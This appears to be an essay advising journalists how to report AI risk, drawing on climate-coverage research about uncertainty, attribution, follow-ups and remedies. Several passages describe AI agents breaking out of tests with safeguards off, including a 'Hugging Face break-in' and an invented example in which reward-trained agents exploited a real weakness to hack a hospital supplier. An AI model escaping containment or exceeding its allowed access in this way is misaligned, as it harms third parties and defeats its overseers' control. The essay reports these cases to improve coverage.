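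On 15 October 2019, BBC News randomly showed its readers one of three versions of an article about unemployment. One version gave the rate as 3.9%, another as "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. In a survey, readers who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, by 0.19 standard deviations. Researchers found no effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. This is unusually direct evidence from a working news site, although the people who chose to answer the survey may differ from other readers.

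The experiments suggest that stating the uncertainty around a number lowers trust only a little. They don't show that it builds trust, though Van der Linden suggested to the University of Cambridge that it might.

For AI, the finding applies better to things investigators can count, such as how many computers an agent reached, than to the chance of extinction. Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present, and note that people tend to dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. A range of expert forecasts also differs from a margin of error, because the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

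Readers may also fail to tell a wide range from a narrow one. In the second online experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain participants thought the figure was. When reporters write that researchers' estimates of a risk run from under 1 percent to over 50 percent, they should add that this is an enormous disagreement.

### Finding the cause of an incident

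In 1988 most reporters wrongly said that Hansen had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. Climate researchers can now assess such a link with an attribution study, in which they estimate how likely an extreme event is in today's climate and how likely it would have been without human emissions. If a certain heat wave has a 10 percent chance of happening each year now and would have had a 2 percent chance without warming, warming has made it five times as likely. The Society of Environmental Journalists lists guides to help reporters use such studies.

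An investigator could study an AI incident in a similar way, by rerunning the same agents with one condition changed. Suppose the agents break out of their test in 24 of 200 runs with some safeguards off, and in 3 of 200 with them on. Switching the safeguards off would seem to make a break-out eight times as likely. But because the second group had only three break-outs, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 26, so a reporter should give that range too.

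Such an experiment would have informed the argument after the Hugging Face break-in, which some people played down because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the guardrails. AI investigators have one advantage over climate researchers, who can't rerun the atmosphere without emissions and have to use models. But an outsider can repeat an AI test only if the company provides the agents and its records, and the agents may behave differently the second time.

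Reporters can also make unrelated failures look like evidence about AI. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* lists a cyberattack on supermarket freezers in Europe and a shutdown at American airports. It says that AI neither caused nor enabled these incidents, but that they seem like omens of a worrying future. They may show that important systems are fragile, but they don't show what AI can do. A reporter who doesn't yet know whether AI was involved should say so in the first few sentences, since many readers will not see a later correction.

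### Returning to the story

Nyhan and colleagues found that the effects of accurate climate coverage fade, and Resolve Philly's *Climate Reporting* (2022) concludes from this that journalists need to "repeat, repeat, repeat". But a follow-up story needs new reporting, because repeating a doubtful claim can make it more believable.

The NPR correspondent Rebecca Hersher visited a valley in Nepal to ask residents about the danger of floods from melting glaciers. Four years later, in August 2026, flash floods killed more than 1,300 people in Nepal and Tibet. Hersher told Columbia Journalism Review that she favours slower stories about people because "disaster is headline-grabbing, but fleeting". Such reporting is hard to sustain, and NPR itself is among the organisations that have shrunk or disbanded their climate desks.

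Reporters can help readers judge AI companies' promises by checking them months later. In NPR's October 2026 interview *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough*, the editor Brett Neely describes a story that did this. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would let outside evaluators examine their products before release. Neely's colleague Huo Jingnan found that evaluators said they were not getting enough time. Researchers also told her that test results do not predict a model's behaviour very well.

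Neely says Coxon's resignation changed the pace of NPR's AI coverage, but he doubts it changed the method. Audiences and NPR's own programmes wanted more stories. His team went back to basic explanations, including a conversation about why people fear for humanity and which fears are exaggerated. It also tried to keep covering present harms. He regrets that NPR took a few days to grasp how serious the Hugging Face break-in was, partly because the information came out "in dribs and drabs". Neely is an editor describing his own team, and a count of its stories might show larger or smaller changes than he noticed.

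Follow-up reporting on AI is also difficult because the technology changes quickly. By the time a reporter has investigated one model, the company may have replaced it. A follow-up will stay relevant longer if it examines the company's conduct, such as whether the company gives evaluators more time with its next model.

### Reporting remedies

Evidence on fear appeals and on messages about collective action modestly supports telling readers what could be done about a danger. Covering Climate Now's *Best Practices for Climate Journalism* recommends examining which solutions work and which don't, and says this is not cheerleading. It also advises scepticism towards companies' environmental promises.

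Scepticism about proposed remedies matters even more for AI than for climate, because AI companies often propose the remedies themselves. Reporters covering independent audits should say who chooses the auditor, what records the auditor can see and whether anyone can stop a release. They should also explain what audits can't do, such as predict how a system will behave in situations that nobody tested.

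A climate reporter can visit a wind farm that is already cutting emissions, but nobody has shown that any law would keep a highly capable AI system under control. AI coverage that always ends on a hopeful remedy may therefore make the problem seem closer to solved than it is.

### Putting AI on other beats

Covering Climate Now urges reporters on every beat, from business to sport, to include climate change where it is relevant. This could reach people who avoid news about the risk itself, but the argument for it is based mostly on journalists' experience. In Boston College's *The impact of AI*, a reporter who covers AI says that journalists should include climate because it can improve a story, rather than for personal reasons.

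In AI coverage, a health reporter could ask whether a hospital's diagnostic software works, and a local government reporter could find out what a data centre will do to electricity bills. These reporters may know less about the technology and accept a company's claims too easily. *If you're not a climate reporter yet, you will be* (Blau, 2021) suggests a partial solution for climate coverage: other desks could work closely with science reporters, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI specialists could similarly check their colleagues' stories.

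Reporters should mention AI's other risks only where they are relevant. A story about a noisy data centre does not need a paragraph on extinction. Including one would add to the confusion between AI and data centres, which the 2026 exit poll combined in one question.

### An opening paragraph rewritten

A reporter might begin a story about an invented incident like this:

> **Rogue AI escapes lab and attacks hospital supplier**
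>
> A rogue AI has escaped its creators and attacked a company that serves hundreds of hospitals, the clearest sign yet that machines could wipe out humanity.

The same facts, with a little more reporting, could produce this:

> **AI agents hacked a hospital supplier during a developer's security test**
>
> AI agents that the developer Norlight was testing broke into the computers of Carden Medical, which supplies about 300 hospitals, Norlight said on Tuesday. Norlight had told the agents to attack practice computers and had switched off some safeguards. It trains agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and when these agents got stuck, they found a real weakness that led outside the test. Carden says that the agents reached between 40 and 60 of its 900 computers, but that every hospital received its supplies. Norlight has not let outside investigators see its records. A Senate bill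 would make companies report such incidents, but would not give investigators access to the records.

The second version reports what Norlight did, which the first omits. It gives a range for something Carden could count and states that nobody outside Norlight has checked its account. It also describes a remedy and a gap in it. It leaves out extinction because one break-in is little evidence of how likely extinction is. If the reporter raises the subject later, a sentence on what surveys of AI researchers have found would help readers more than one frightening quotation.

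However, the second version is longer and less exciting. In the 63-country climate experiment, an alarming message made people more willing to share information, so the first version might well reach more readers. An editor could shorten the second by moving the Senate bill further down, but should keep Norlight's decision to switch off safeguards near the top. Three months later, a reporter could ask whether Norlight had opened its records.

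### Whether journalists should build support

Some of this advice comes from people who want climate action, and critics object that a journalist's job is to inform the public. Politicsweb's *A climate change propaganda handbook* attacks a list of ten tips from Covering Climate Now, which it says had more than 460 news and media partners. In the Columbia Journalism Review, Covering Climate Now says its aims include a public conversation "that creates an engaged public". Cattel, in *Best Practices for Improving Climate Coverage*, asks how better stories can move people towards collective action.

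"Propaganda" is a poor description of advice to explain the causes of a flood or question a company's promises. But the critics have a point about one item. *Best Practices for Climate Journalism* says that "if one accepts the science, one cannot deny the need for rapid, forceful action", and that pieces ridiculing climate activism do not belong in news outlets. This treats a political choice as a scientific finding, as Boykoff and Boykoff did with mandatory measures. The mistake would be worse for AI, because experts don't even agree on how large the danger is.

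Most of these practices give readers a more accurate idea of how large and how certain a risk is, so reporters can defend them without wanting any particular policy. The aim is to inform readers accurately, and public support may change as a result. A newsroom can test whether it has this aim by asking if it would give reassuring facts, such as a finding that AI did not cause an outage, as much prominence as alarming ones.

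Proportionate coverage still requires a judgement about the risk. Harlan quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, who thinks AI is more likely than climate change to end humanity. He also quotes Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, who objects that climate change is already killing people. Both could be right, because Ord compares the worst outcomes and Stokes compares harm that has already happened. An editor dividing reporters between the two subjects has to decide how much each comparison matters.

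Funding can also affect that decision. NPR announced a grant from the Tarbell Center for its AI coverage the week of the interview, and the host raised it on air. Neely answered that NPR requires full editorial independence and does not show funders its work. That answer may not satisfy listeners, but they know about the grant and can take it into account.

The host also asked whether Neely's team ever looked like "the doomer desk". Neely replied that the disruption from AI is visible now, while its benefits are "still a little bit theoretical". Extinction is theoretical too, so by the same standard it would get less space than the harms reporters can document. That rule is reasonable on most days, but a newsroom that always followed it would have published little about the ozone layer in 1974, when the danger was still a prediction.
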